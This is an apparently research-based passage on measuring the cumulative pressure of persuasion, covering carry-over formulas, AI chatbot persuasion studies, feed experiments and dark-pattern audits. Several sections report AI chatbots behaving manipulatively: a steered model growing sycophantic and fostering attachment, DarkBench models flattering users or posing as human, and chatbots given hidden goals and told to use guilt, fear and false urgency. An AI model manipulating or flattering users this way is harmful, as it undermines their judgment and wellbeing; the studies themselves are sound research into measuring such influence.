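Here x(t) is the number of new exposures in a period, such as a week, and k is the share of the previous total that carries over into that period. The result, a(t), is the accumulated exposure that still has an effect. *When Predictive Fit Misleads* (2026) uses this formula in marketing mix models, which use statistics to estimate how much each kind of advertising contributes to a company's sales.

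If a person sees one advertisement a week and half of the accumulated exposure survives from each week to the next (k = 0.5), the total is 1 in the first week. In the second week, half of that remains and the new advertisement adds 1, which gives 1.5. The third week gives 1.75. The total approaches 2 but never passes it, because at 2 the weekly loss would equal what the new advertisement adds. The general limit is x/(1−k), where x is the exposure added each week. If the advertisements stop, the total halves every week.

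The formula still treats every unit of accumulated exposure as equally effective, so analysts apply a curve of diminishing returns to the total, a. A common choice is the Hill curve, which in its simplest form gives the effect as a fraction, a/(1+a), of the largest possible effect.

| Week | New exposure | Carried over | Accumulated exposure | Effect, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
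| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.75 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.875 | 1.875 | 0.65 |
| Limit | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.67 |

Accumulated exposure doubles between the first week and the limit, but the effect rises by only a third. The curve also makes timing matter. The weekly effects of ten exposures spread over ten weeks add up to about 7.6, compared with 3.9 for ten exposures in one week. Without the curve, the weekly totals would add up to the same amount for both schedules, because each exposure contributes 1, then 0.5, then 0.25 and so on, whenever it happens.

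These results depend on the shape of the curve. Another version of the Hill curve is S-shaped, so the first exposures do little, the next ones do more and the gains then level off, much as when an advertisement wears in. With one such curve, the effect in the example would rise from 0.5 to 0.8 rather than to 0.67. *When Predictive Fit Misleads* compares C-shaped and S-shaped versions of two curves and treats all four as economically plausible, although they imply different returns, especially at low spending. None of the four turns downward, so none can represent an advertisement that has worn out and begun to put people off.

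The carry-over formula also has more than one version. *A Synthetic Benchmark Dataset with Endogenous Marketing Spend* (2026), which presents simulated sales data for testing marketing models, divides the accumulated total by the sum of the weights on current and past weeks. The total for one exposure a week then approaches 1 instead of 2, because carry-over spreads the effect of each exposure over time without enlarging it. Either version works if used consistently, but an auditor who scored one company with the undivided version and a rival with the divided one would make the first company's pressure look twice as high. The simulated channels have surviving shares (k) from 0.2 to 0.7. In the undivided version, these would give limits of 1.25 and about 3.3 for the same weekly exposure, so a guess at k can change the answer considerably.

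### How long the effect of a conversation lasts

Follow-up surveys give a rough value of k for conversations with AI. Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants for their opinions again one month after the first experiment in the levers study, and found that 36% to 42% of the immediate effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

Suppose a chatbot talks with the same person once a month, each conversation moves the person by 10 points, and 40% of the accumulated effect remains by the next conversation. The total effect would be 10 points after the first conversation, 14 after the second and 15.6 after the third. It would approach 10/(1−0.4), or about 16.7 points.

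That limit is an upper bound for this calculation, which assumes that every later conversation persuades as well as the first. This is doubtful. A chatbot that has already used its best evidence may have little new to offer. The people who were easiest to persuade have already shifted their views, and those near the top of the scale have little room to move further. Some may also notice that the chatbot keeps returning to the same subject, and become suspicious or stop talking to it. If each conversation after the first added only 5 points, the total would settle at about 8.3, below its level straight after the first conversation, and repetition would mostly make up for forgetting.

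The calculation also assumes that the same share of an effect remains from each month to the next, which could make the limit too low. At 40% a month, only about 1% would remain after five months and practically nothing after ten. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that considerably more remained. They recontacted 2,782 people who had discussed political issues with an AI or a human persuader five to ten months earlier, usually about ten. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, so about 14% remained, although the confidence interval for the later figure is 0.4 to 3.3 points. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to an undetectable 0.4.

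The two follow-ups together suggest that opinions slip back quickly at first and then much more slowly, so what remains from repeated conversations can build up. Suppose that 40% of each conversation's effect remained after one month and at least 14% remained over the next nine months. After eleven monthly conversations, the latest would contribute 10 points, the one before it 4 and the other nine at least 1.4 each. If the effects simply added, the total would be at least 26.6 points. The two studies used different models and samples, so this is only an illustration, but it shows that 16.7 points is a safe upper bound only if the effect shrinks by the same proportion every month.

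Changes in behavior may not last as long as changes in opinion. In another experiment by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, an AI raised donations to Save the Children by an average of 21 pence out of a £1 bonus. About four and a half months later, the researchers detected no effect on a new decision about donating.

To measure directly whether persuasion accumulates, a study has to randomly assign some people to one persuasive conversation and others to several. In an eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, a stealth chatbot had little effect on political views, but participants assigned to it averaged only about 1.2 conversations in which it argued its side, so the experiment barely tested heavy repetition. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the right schedule, with four weekly conversations from each of 770 Italian adults, who discussed the same topic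 with the same model every time. Participants reported after each session how much the conversation had changed their opinion, so the data can show whether reported changes were smaller in the fourth week than in the first. However, the data cannot show how much four conversations persuade compared with one, because every participant in the dataset completed all four and the models were instructed to point out fallacies rather than to argue for a chosen position.

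### Four weeks with a relationship-seeking chatbot

Repeated contact can also change how people feel about the source. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a large randomized trial that measured both the strength of the influence and its repetition. The trial studied the effects of a chatbot that behaves as if it wants a personal relationship with the user, by joking, expressing simulated emotions, claiming to have had personal experiences and showing an interest in the user's life.

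The researchers controlled the strength of this behavior with a steering vector. A language model converts text into lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them layer by layer into a reply. A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to the activations at one layer to push replies toward a particular behavior. Kirk and colleagues trained theirs on about 16,000 pairs of replies, in which one reply sought a relationship and the other avoided one.

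The researchers then multiplied the vector by a number, λ (lambda), to set its strength. At λ = 0, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B model behaved as usual. At λ = 1, adding the full vector made it as warm and personal as the trial allowed, and at λ = −1, subtracting the vector made it cold and formal. The trial also used settings of −0.5 and 0.5. In a preliminary test with 297 people, ratings of the model's relationship-seeking rose linearly with λ, and its replies stayed coherent. When simulated users asked for a different style mid-conversation, the steered model barely changed, but models given their style through a written prompt shifted by about 4 points on a ten-point scale.

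The vector made the model more sycophantic, or prone to telling users what they want to hear, as well as warmer. Its sycophancy score rose from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = 1.5, a slightly wider range of λ than the trial used. People who grew attached to the warmer versions may have been responding partly to the model agreeing with them.

In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults signed up to talk with one version of the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned the version, the subject (personal wellbeing or UK politics) and whether the chatbot could use its earlier conversations with the person. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered a follow-up survey after a month without further contact. The researchers did not randomly assign people to one trial or the other, so differences between the trials are weaker evidence than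 differences within them.

A moderate dose had the strongest effects. How much people liked the chatbot, how attached they became to it and how much they wanted AI companionship in future all peaked at around λ = 0.5 and were lower at λ = 1. Commercial models were fairly close to that peak. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models from 2023 to 2025 on the same behavior, and the median model released in 2025 corresponded to λ = 0.28. A measure that assumed more warmth always means more pressure would rank the λ = 1 version above the λ = 0.5 version, even though people became more attached to the latter.

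The relationship-seeking versions of the chatbot lost some of their appeal with repeated use. In the first session, people rated them 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding versions, on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, as people found the relationship-seeking versions a little less engaging and the relationship-avoiding ones more so. They rated the two kinds as equally helpful throughout, and giving the chatbot a memory of earlier conversations had no detectable effect on its appeal.

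Attachment, by contrast, grew. Each week, participants rated how sad they felt that the week's conversations were over, which the researchers call separation distress. It averaged 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions and rose by about 1.9 points a week across all versions. The rise was slightly faster at higher doses, but that difference was barely statistically significant. Most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access, so it may reflect the approaching goodbye as well as repetition. However, participants felt less understood by the chatbot as the month went on.

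An auditor who tracked only engagement would have concluded that the chatbot's pull was fading, even though separation distress was growing. No single surviving share or curve of diminishing returns can describe both trends. For 23.0% of participants, liking fell while separation distress rose. This count includes people whose ratings changed only slightly, because the researchers classified them by the direction of change alone. The pattern was more common with the relationship-seeking versions, by about one additional person for every 23 exposed. The difference was one additional person in 11 between people who discussed personal matters with a relationship-seeking version and people who discussed politics with a relationship-avoiding one. A month with the relationship-seeking versions brought no measurable improvement in emotional or social health.

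Some effects appeared only in the trial with repeated contact. After a month of conversations, people who had used the relationship-seeking versions were about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship than those who had used the relationship-avoiding ones. They also rated AI systems in general about 5 points more likely to be conscious and to have feelings. Neither difference was detectable a month after a single session.

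## How do researchers count how many people were reached?

Kirk and colleagues could record who talked with their chatbot and how often. Outside an experiment, researchers have to estimate how many people an influence reached and how often each person encountered it. Advertisers use gross rating points for this, but the score doesn't show which people the pressure falls on, and it is hard to calculate for feeds that differ between users.

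### Gross rating points

A campaign's gross rating points are its reach, as a percentage of the audience, multiplied by its average frequency (Marketing Dictionary, *Gross rating point*). A campaign that reaches 40% of a town an average of five times scores 40 × 5 = 200, and one that reaches the whole town twice also scores 200. Dividing the score by 100 gives the average number of exposures per resident, which is two in both cases.

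The narrow campaign reaches 40% of the town five times each and misses everyone else, while the broad one reaches everyone twice. Later exposures usually add less than earlier ones, so the total effect depends on how a campaign spreads its exposures. On the simplest Hill curve, a/(1+a), where a is the number of exposures, five exposures produce 83% of the largest possible effect on a person and two produce 67%. Averaged over the whole town, the narrow campaign achieves 33% of the maximum and the broad one 67%, so two campaigns with the same score can differ twofold in effect. The ranking also depends on the curve. If the first two exposures did almost nothing, the narrow campaign could have the larger effect.

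SRDS's *Gross Rating Points (GRP) Calculator* points out that average frequency also hides differences among the people reached. An average of five could mean that everyone saw the advertisement five times, or that half saw it once and half nine times. In the uneven case, the narrow campaign would achieve only 28% of the maximum. An auditor therefore needs to know how many people had one exposure, how many had two, and so on.

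The average also has to cover only the people the campaign reached. Traffic Safety Marketing's *What Is All That Foreign Language?*, a US government guide, defines frequency as the average number of times people are exposed, but doesn't specify which people. Someone who averaged over the whole town would get a frequency of two for the narrow campaign, then multiply it by 40 and get a score of 80 instead of 200.

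### Counting exposures in personalized feeds

Everyone watching a television channel at the same moment sees the same advertisement, but a recommender system shows each user something different and adjusts it based on what that user does next. Researchers therefore need other ways to find out what people saw.

The platform's own logs are the most complete record. They can cover every user, on phones as well as computers, but the company largely decides which outsiders may see them because legal access is limited. Logs also record what appeared on a screen, not what someone read or believed.

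Users can donate a record of their own feeds. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, paid participants to install a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in their feeds, and to upload the resulting file. Only 599 of the 4,965 people who completed the study provided their feeds at the end. People who agree may differ from those who refuse, and 100 posts on a desktop computer are a small sample of seven weeks of use.

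Researchers can also create automated accounts, known as sock puppets, and record what the platform shows them. Duskin, Schafer and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew*, ran 20 such accounts on Twitter around the 2022 US midterm elections. Each began by following one Senate candidate, then followed more accounts twice a day. The sock puppets never liked or posted anything, so the study isolated the influence of the accounts they followed but didn't capture how a feed adapts to a user's reactions.

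Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, made their accounts behave more like users. They ran 1,120 accounts on X for 24 days, starting with the November 2024 US election. A language model, given a fixed persona based on census and political survey data, responded to each post by liking it, following its author, reading the replies or ignoring it. Accounts with the same persona followed the same instructions, but some presented a different age, gender or location to the platform. Any systematic difference between their feeds therefore came from the platform's response to that detail.

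The accounts logged more than 200,000 exposures. X's algorithmic feed contained more toxic, polarizing and right-leaning posts than the chronological feed of followed accounts. Changing the displayed age, gender or location made little difference on average, but it increased some kinds of content for some personas and reduced them for others, which the average alone would not show. Automated accounts show what a platform would serve to a certain type of user, but not how many such users exist or whether the posts would persuade them.

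A browser extension can record and rearrange what real people see. This lets researchers randomly assign people to different feeds without the platform's cooperation and survey them afterwards. The main weakness is that these extensions do not work inside phone apps.

| Method | What it can record | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Platform logs | What appeared on every user's screen, on any device | Attention and belief, and whatever the company withholds |
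| Donated data | The feeds of real users | People who decline, and activity the tool doesn't capture |
| Automated accounts | What the platform serves to a chosen type of user | Real people's reactions, and how many users resemble the account |
| Browser extensions | What participants see and do, and how they respond to a changed feed | Phone apps, and people unwilling to install the software |

Researchers also have to decide whether to report exposure as a share of the feed or as a number of posts. Total pressure depends on the number of posts, which can rise even when their share of the feed falls. Duskin and colleagues cite a Twitter experiment by Bandy and Lazovich (2023) in which people saw more abusive posts in total with the algorithmic feed than with the chronological one, even though those posts made up a smaller share of what they saw.

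### Vaccine stories on Facebook

Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand combined exposure with persuasive effect in a study that *Science* published in 2024. They estimated how much stories on Facebook had reduced Americans' intentions to get a COVID-19 vaccine during the first three months of 2021. MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) describes how they did it:

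1. They showed thousands of survey participants headlines from 130 vaccine-related stories and measured how the headlines changed their intentions to get vaccinated.
2. They asked other people to rate the headlines on qualities such as plausibility and political leaning. Only one quality reliably predicted a headline's effect, which was how strongly it suggested that the vaccine harmed people's health.
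3. They used ratings from the public and language-processing software to predict the effect of 13,206 vaccine-related links that had been widely viewed on Facebook.
4. They combined each link's predicted effect with Facebook's data on how many people had viewed it.

The links received 2.7 billion views, of which 8.7 million, or 0.3%, went to links that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation. CIDRAP's *Study*, a news article from an infectious disease center at the University of Minnesota, gives the estimated effects. Flagged links reduced vaccination intentions more per view, but their total effect was only 0.05 percentage points per Facebook user. Unflagged stories that cast doubt on the vaccine reduced intentions by 2.28 points, about 46 times as much.

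A rough calculation shows why the figure for flagged links is so small. Facebook had about 233 million US users, so 8.7 million views is about one view for every 27 users. In the survey experiments, false claims about the vaccine lowered intentions to get vaccinated by 1.5 points. Dividing 1.5 by 27 gives 0.056, close to the published estimate.

The most-viewed link was a *Chicago Tribune* story about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after being vaccinated. It had 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged links combined. If its headline had one-sixth of the flagged links' average effect per view, it would have done as much harm as all of them together. The article said the cause of death was uncertain, but most people who saw the headline probably never opened it.

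The estimate depends heavily on applying the survey results to Facebook. *Effects of Antivaccine Tweets on COVID-19 Vaccinations, Cases, and Deaths* (2024) describes this as an extrapolation from experiments on a set of headlines. Survey participants are paid to look at a headline, whereas someone scrolling through Facebook may barely notice it. A person's fifth story about vaccine deaths also probably changes their intentions less than the first. The stories may also have reached many people who had already decided against the vaccine, and whose intention to get it could not fall any further.

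Other experiments give mixed results on the effect of a single exposure. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, concludes that the average effect of misinformation on health intentions is small. If Allen, Watts and Rand overestimated every headline's effect by the same proportion, both totals would be too high but the 46-fold ratio would still hold. The ratio would change only if the proportional error differed between the two kinds of story.

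The ratio may also depend on moderation. If Facebook limited the spread of flagged posts, that policy partly caused their low reach, and falsehoods might have done much more harm without it.

People also don't always act on their vaccination intentions. A drop of 2.28 points among 233 million users would mean about 5.3 million fewer people intending to get vaccinated. In an exploratory analysis, the researchers estimated that as many as 3 million more Americans could have been vaccinated if Facebook users had not seen the skeptical stories. This estimate is much less certain than the count of views.

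*Effects of Antivaccine Tweets* uses records of actual vaccinations rather than survey answers about whether people intend to get vaccinated. Its epidemic model combines these records with COVID-19 cases and the number of antivaccine tweets that people in each US county were exposed to. The version of the model in which exposure increased vaccine hesitancy fitted the data best. But the study did not set how many tweets people in each county saw, so other differences between counties could explain some of the result.

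### One message to 61 million people

Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012), in *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*, measured a very small effect on a very large audience. The experiment included every adult in the US who visited Facebook on November 2, 2010, the day of the congressional elections. About 60 million of them saw a message at the top of their feed that encouraged them to vote. It included a link to local polling places, an "I Voted" button and pictures of up to six friends who had already clicked the button. About 611,000 people saw the same message without the pictures, and a control group of about 613,000 saw no message.

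The researchers matched 6.3 million users to public voting records. Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among people who saw the message with pictures than in the control group. The message without pictures had no detectable effect.

An ordinary survey experiment would almost certainly miss an effect this small. Researchers would need roughly 250,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 0.39-point difference in turnout. Even with millions of people, the estimate was imprecise. Its standard error was 0.17 points, so any effect from about 0.06 to 0.72 points would fit the data.

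Bond and colleagues estimated that the message directly brought about 60,000 extra people to the polls. Multiplying 0.39% by 60 million would give about 234,000, but they counted only users they could match to voting records. Their total is therefore based on a conservative count of the people reached, but it is no more certain than the 0.39-point effect used to calculate it.

The message also affected people through their friends. The researchers identified close friends by how often two people interacted on Facebook, and the average user had about ten. For each close friend who saw the message with pictures, a person was 0.224 percentage points more likely to vote. Other Facebook friends had no detectable effect on voting. Across all close friendships, this added about 280,000 votes, more than four times the direct effect.

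These indirect votes are harder to estimate than the direct ones. Bond and colleagues chose the cutoff for a close friend arbitrarily, and the effect per friend was only slightly larger than the range their simulations produced by chance. But if influence does spread this way, counting only the people who saw a message understates how many it affected.

It also complicates the comparison with a control group. About 98% of the users in the experiment saw the message with pictures, so nearly everyone in the control group had friends who had seen it. Whatever those friends passed on raised turnout in both groups, so the difference between the groups leaves it out. The 0.39 points measure the effect of one person seeing the message, not the effect of the whole campaign compared with no campaign.

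### What happens when researchers change the feed

Recommender systems can influence people by changing which messages they see, without writing any themselves. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues tested this on X during the 2024 US election campaign in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024; published in *Science* in 2025). A browser extension sent each participant's feed to a language model to identify posts expressing hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. For seven days, the extension either moved these posts far down the feed or added more of them. Control groups kept their normal feeds.

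The 1,256 participants each viewed an average of 158 posts a day, nearly as many as each of Morosini and colleagues' automated accounts logged in total over 24 days. About 10.6% of the posts, or roughly 17 a day, were hostile or antidemocratic. Moving these posts down the feed cut exposure to them by 91%, and adding more raised it by 23%.

Participants rated their feelings toward the other party on a scale from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Ratings rose by 2.1 points when the extension reduced exposure and fell by 2.5 points when it increased exposure. The effects were about the same size, even though the reduction removed about 15 posts a day and the increase added only about four. The first few extra posts may matter most, but the confidence intervals are too wide to tell. The added posts also all matched the participant's own political side, which may have made them more effective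 than the average hostile post.

An auditor who counted every post that a platform delivered could greatly overestimate exposure. The extension moved an average of 85 hostile posts per person per day down the feed, about five times as many as people normally viewed, probably because a feed loads many posts that its user never scrolls to.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer experiment with 9,386 people on Facebook, X and Reddit. For six months, from before the 2024 election until after the presidential inauguration, an extension gave people either their normal feeds or feeds from one of five alternative algorithms. Some algorithms promoted posts that showed qualities such as compassion and curiosity, or that would appeal to both Democrats and Republicans. Another added news from reliable sources across the political spectrum.

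Together, the alternative algorithms reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between how warmly people felt toward their own party and the other one shrank by about 1.5 points out of 100. Stray and colleagues contrast this with an average of 5.4 points in a meta-analysis of other attempts to reduce partisan hostility, most of which involved a single session. A platform could apply a new algorithm to all its users and keep it running, so the smaller effect per person could still produce a larger total reduction across a population.

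The extension could not change feeds on phones, where people do most of their social media browsing, so participants assigned to an alternative algorithm probably still saw many ordinary posts. This would make the algorithm's effect look smaller than it was. Stray and colleagues also expect a larger effect if a platform changed its algorithm for everyone, because the people who write posts would adapt to it. That is plausible, but the experiment could not test it. The alternative algorithms also changed daily use, which fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and rose by 0.32 minutes on X, so a new ranking can alter the number of exposures as well as their content.

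In the summer of 2023, Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned X users to the platform's existing algorithmic feed or its chronological feed for about seven weeks. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic feed moved an index of political attitudes 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, 25.2% of those who switched thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who did not. Switching to the chronological feed had no detectable effect on the attitudes of people who had been using the algorithmic feed.

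This asymmetry matters for any test of reach that removes an influence. If the algorithm has already changed what people think or whom they follow, turning it off for a few weeks may make it look as if it had no influence. However, people had chosen their original feeds, so the asymmetry may instead have arisen because those who picked the chronological one were easier to influence. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and other recorded characteristics, but they could not rule out differences in personality.

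### The algorithm's share and the user's share

People see some posts because they chose to follow the author and others because an algorithm selected them. No study here gives a reliable percentage for each. Duskin and colleagues found that the accounts a sock puppet followed affected the political slant of its feed more than the algorithm did. The algorithm shifted the feed slightly to the right, whichever side the followed accounts were on.

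In the data that Gauthier and colleagues collected, conservative posts made up 14.6% of the chronological feed and 17.1% of the algorithmic one. If the chronological feed represents users' own choices, the algorithm added roughly 2.5 percentage points, or about 15% of the conservative posts in the algorithmic feed.

The same calculation makes no sense for news organizations. Their posts made up 26.7% of the chronological feed but 11.3% of the algorithmic one, so the algorithm's contribution would be negative. It is clearer to report what people saw with the algorithm and what they would have seen without it than to divide a feed into percentages.

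Chronological feeds also include posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) examined Twitter feeds from February 2023 and counted, in the chronological feeds, about 7,400 accounts that the users followed and 4,800 that they didn't. The latter appeared because people the users followed had retweeted them. A researcher who classified every post by its original author would wrongly conclude that an algorithm had supplied these retweeted posts.

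The algorithm also influences whom people follow. In the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, people who switched to the algorithmic feed became more likely to follow conservative political activists. In their chronological feeds, the share of posts from conservative accounts would have been 9 percentage points higher than for people who had never switched. This estimate is imprecise because few feeds were donated (confidence interval 2.6 to 15.5 points). Anyone comparing the algorithmic and chronological feeds at the end of the seven weeks would have attributed those extra posts to the users' own choices, even though the algorithm had led people to follow the accounts.

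## Does counting pushy features show how hard a system pushes?

Reach and frequency give the number of exposures, but calculating total pressure also requires the strength of each one. Measuring strength takes an experiment, and auditors can rarely run one on every website or chatbot they want to check. Counting pushy features is much easier because it requires no participants. An auditor can search thousands of shopping sites for countdown timers, or thousands of chatbot replies for appeals to guilt. These counts describe what a system does, but so far they have been a poor guide to how much it influences people.

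### Dark-pattern audits

A dark pattern is an interface design that steers users into choices they would not otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box that adds insurance to an order. Auditors start with a list of types of dark pattern. They visit websites themselves or use a crawler, software that opens pages automatically, and match what they find to the list. They usually report the share of sites with at least one dark pattern.

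*Dark Patterns at Scale* (Mathur, Acar and colleagues, 2019) audited about 11,000 shopping websites. A crawler opened about 53,000 product pages, put products in the cart and went on to the checkout, saving text along the way. Software grouped similar text, and the researchers read the groups. They found 1,818 dark patterns of 15 types on 1,254 sites, about 11% of those audited. Low-stock warnings (632), countdown timers (393) and notices about what other shoppers were doing (313) made up almost three-quarters of the patterns. The researchers found outright deception on 183 sites, such as a timer that ran out without the offer ending.

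Regulators tend to check for dark patterns by hand. In early 2024, the International Consumer Protection and Enforcement Network, which links national consumer authorities, examined 642 websites and apps that sold subscriptions. It found at least one dark pattern on 75.7% of them and more than one on 66.8%. Privacy authorities ran a parallel sweep of about 1,000 websites and apps and found at least one on 97%.

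Shares from different audits are comparable only if the lists of dark patterns, the methods and the kinds of site match. The share rose sevenfold in five years because the audits differed in these ways, not because dark patterns became seven times as common. The 2019 crawler read only text, so it missed most tricks of color and layout, and it never bought a subscription and tried to cancel it. The consumer authorities chose subscription sellers, which have an obvious reason to make canceling difficult. The privacy authorities' list included long or hard-to-read privacy policies, which few companies avoid.

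Even a perfect count would leave out most of what determines total pressure. A site with one pre-ticked box and a site with ten tricks both count once in the share of sites that use such features. Counting instances instead gives a small timer the same weight as a hidden subscription. Neither figure includes how many customers a site has, how often they visit or what they would have done without the tricks. Mathur and colleagues found dark patterns more often on popular sites, so the 11% of sites that used them may well have served more than 11% of shoppers.

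### Mild and aggressive interfaces

In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021) measured how these designs affect people's choices. They asked more than 1,700 American adults about privacy, then said they had enrolled the participants in an identity-theft protection service that would be free at first and later charge a monthly fee. Participants could keep or refuse the service, and the researchers randomly assigned how hard it was to refuse.

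| Interface | What participants had to do to refuse | Share who accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Click "Decline" | 11.3% |
| Mild | Pass over a recommended "accept" button, then click a statement that they did not want to protect their data, and give a reason | 25.8% |
| Aggressive | Do all of that, then sit through timed screens about identity theft and answer a confusing final question | 41.9% |

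The mild interface more than doubled acceptance, and the aggressive one nearly quadrupled it. Price mattered much less than the interface. Acceptance was about the same whether the service would later cost $2.99 or $8.99 a month.

The aggressive interface also left participants in a worse mood than the plain version did, and more of them abandoned the study. The mild interface provoked no such backlash, so a company that uses it gains sales without the complaints and lost customers that the aggressive version risks. For every 1,000 visitors, the aggressive version would sign up 419 people and the mild version 258. If the aggressive version drove away more than about 38% of visitors before they decided, the mild one would sign up more people overall. A mild design can also stay in place for years because nobody is angry enough to report it. Participants with less education were more susceptible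 to the mild interface than those with more.

A simple count would rank the two interfaces correctly here, because the aggressive one contained everything in the mild one and more. It would do worse with different kinds of dark pattern. In a second experiment, Luguri and Strahilevitz found that hidden information, trick questions and obstruction worked especially well. Loaded wording and appeals to what other people do worked moderately well, and messages telling people to act now did not increase acceptance at all. Yet Mathur and colleagues found 393 countdown timers and only 14 hidden subscriptions. A count that gives every item equal weight would mostly reflect features like the timers, even if the hidden subscriptions did more to change what people bought. (Urgency may work better for a hotel room than for identity-theft protection, which nobody expects to sell out.)

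Weighting each item by its measured effect would solve part of the problem, but it would require an experiment for each item, and probably for each kind of product. That would remove much of the advantage of counting.

### Scoring the language of a message

Text offers more to count than an interface does. The Persuasion Index by Gong and colleagues breaks its 15 dimensions into 55 narrower features. The urgency dimension, for instance, covers limited time and limited availability. For most features, the software counts matching words and phrases per 100 tokens (words, roughly) and converts that rate, r, into a score between 0 and 1:

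score = 1 − e^(−0.5r)

Four urgent phrases in a 200-word message give a rate of 2 per 100 words and a score of 0.63. Eight phrases score 0.86 and sixteen score 0.98, so quadrupling the urgent phrases raises the score by only about half. The score levels off because Gong and colleagues chose a curve to suit how often such phrases occur in their texts. They did not base it on how readers respond, although repetition also has diminishing returns in people. Each dimension's score is the average of its features' scores.

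The index detects rhetoric fairly well. To test it, the researchers showed people pairs of texts, one that the software had scored high on a dimension and one that it had scored low, without revealing which was which. People picked the high-scoring text as the stronger example in 86.2% of 289 comparisons.

Gong and colleagues also tested whether the 55 features could predict persuasion in four existing collections of English arguments.

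| Texts | What counted as success | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of short arguments | People judged one more convincing than the other | 77.5% |
| Pairs of arguments rated for quality | One received a better rating than the other | 59.0% |
| Replies in an online debate forum | The person who started the debate said the reply had changed their view | 58.5% |
| Arguments in a persuasion experiment | A reader's agreement rose by more than one point | 53.3% |

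The predictions were best where people judged which argument was more convincing, and worst in the one collection that measured attitudes before and after reading. About a third of the arguments in that collection succeeded. Of those the model predicted would succeed, 36% did, so an auditor using it would have done only slightly better than by picking arguments at random. GPT-4o, which read the same arguments without the index, did no better. The problem may be less the software than the idea that a text alone determines whether it persuades.

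The same feature can also help in one setting and do nothing in another. Clear logical structure strongly predicted which short argument people found convincing, but it had no detectable relationship with success in the other three collections. Direct address, personal pronouns and other signs of an engaging style were associated with less persuasion in all four. Adding up the 15 scores would therefore count an engaging style as extra pressure, even though it may have made the messages less persuasive. Gong and colleagues present the index as a profile of a message's rhetoric. For that purpose, it has a clear advantage over a list of manipulative tricks because it includes evidence and statistics, which made chatbots most persuasive in the levers study.

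DarkBench, by Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), applies the idea of a dark-pattern audit to chatbots. Its 660 prompts are designed to bring out six kinds of behavior: favoring the developer's own products, encouraging emotional attachment, flattering users by agreeing with them, posing as human, producing harmful content, and changing a text's meaning while claiming only to rephrase it. The 14 models tested, all now old, showed such behavior in 48% of conversations on average.

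Language models labeled only the chatbots' replies. A high DarkBench score shows that a chatbot often produces text matching a description of a dark pattern. It doesn't show that anyone bought the developer's product or stayed in a conversation longer, because the benchmark has no users. Akbulut and colleagues raise the same objection to manipulation benchmarks in general, arguing that an attempt succeeds only if a person changes their mind, so a test without people can measure attempts but not success.

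### Google DeepMind's test of manipulative cues

Akbulut and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, measured both attempts at manipulation and their success in the study of 10,101 people described earlier. They ran nine experiments, one for each subject (public policy, finance or health) in each of three countries. About a third of participants read the one-sided information cards, and the rest exchanged at least five messages with one of the two versions of the chatbot. The researchers gave both versions a hidden goal, but instructed one to use manipulative cues and the other not to deceive people or invent information.

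The researchers looked for eight cues:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- "othering and maligning", or blaming and disparaging an out-group
- casting doubt on the people and institutions around the user
- casting doubt on the user's own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

Fear, guilt and maligning were the most common cues. With the instruction, 30.3% of replies in the policy experiments contained at least one cue, compared with 8.8% without it.

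The next table compares how many people changed their beliefs. "Changed sides" covers people who initially opposed the position that the chatbot or the cards favored. "Grew firmer" covers people who were initially neutral or in favor and moved at least halfway to the end of the scale.

| Outcome | Information cards | Chatbot with a goal | Chatbot with a goal and cues | Detectable difference between the chatbots? |
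|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% | No |
| Policy: grew firmer | 47% | 55% | 56% | No |
| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% | No |
| Finance: grew firmer | 17% | 42% | 49% | Yes |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% | Yes |
| Health: grew firmer | 58% | 50% | 59% | Yes |

In the policy experiments, one chatbot used cues in 30.3% of its replies, while the goal-only chatbot used them in 8.8%. The first changed the minds of about 3 percentage points more participants, a difference that chance could easily produce. The cues may still have had an effect, since a rough calculation from the number of participants suggests that the data would also fit a true gain of as much as 9 points. But an auditor who used the cue rate to measure strength, and counted the cards as free of cues, would have expected a larger difference in minds changed between the two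 chatbots than between the goal-only chatbot and the cards. The difference between the goal-only chatbot and the cards was in fact larger.

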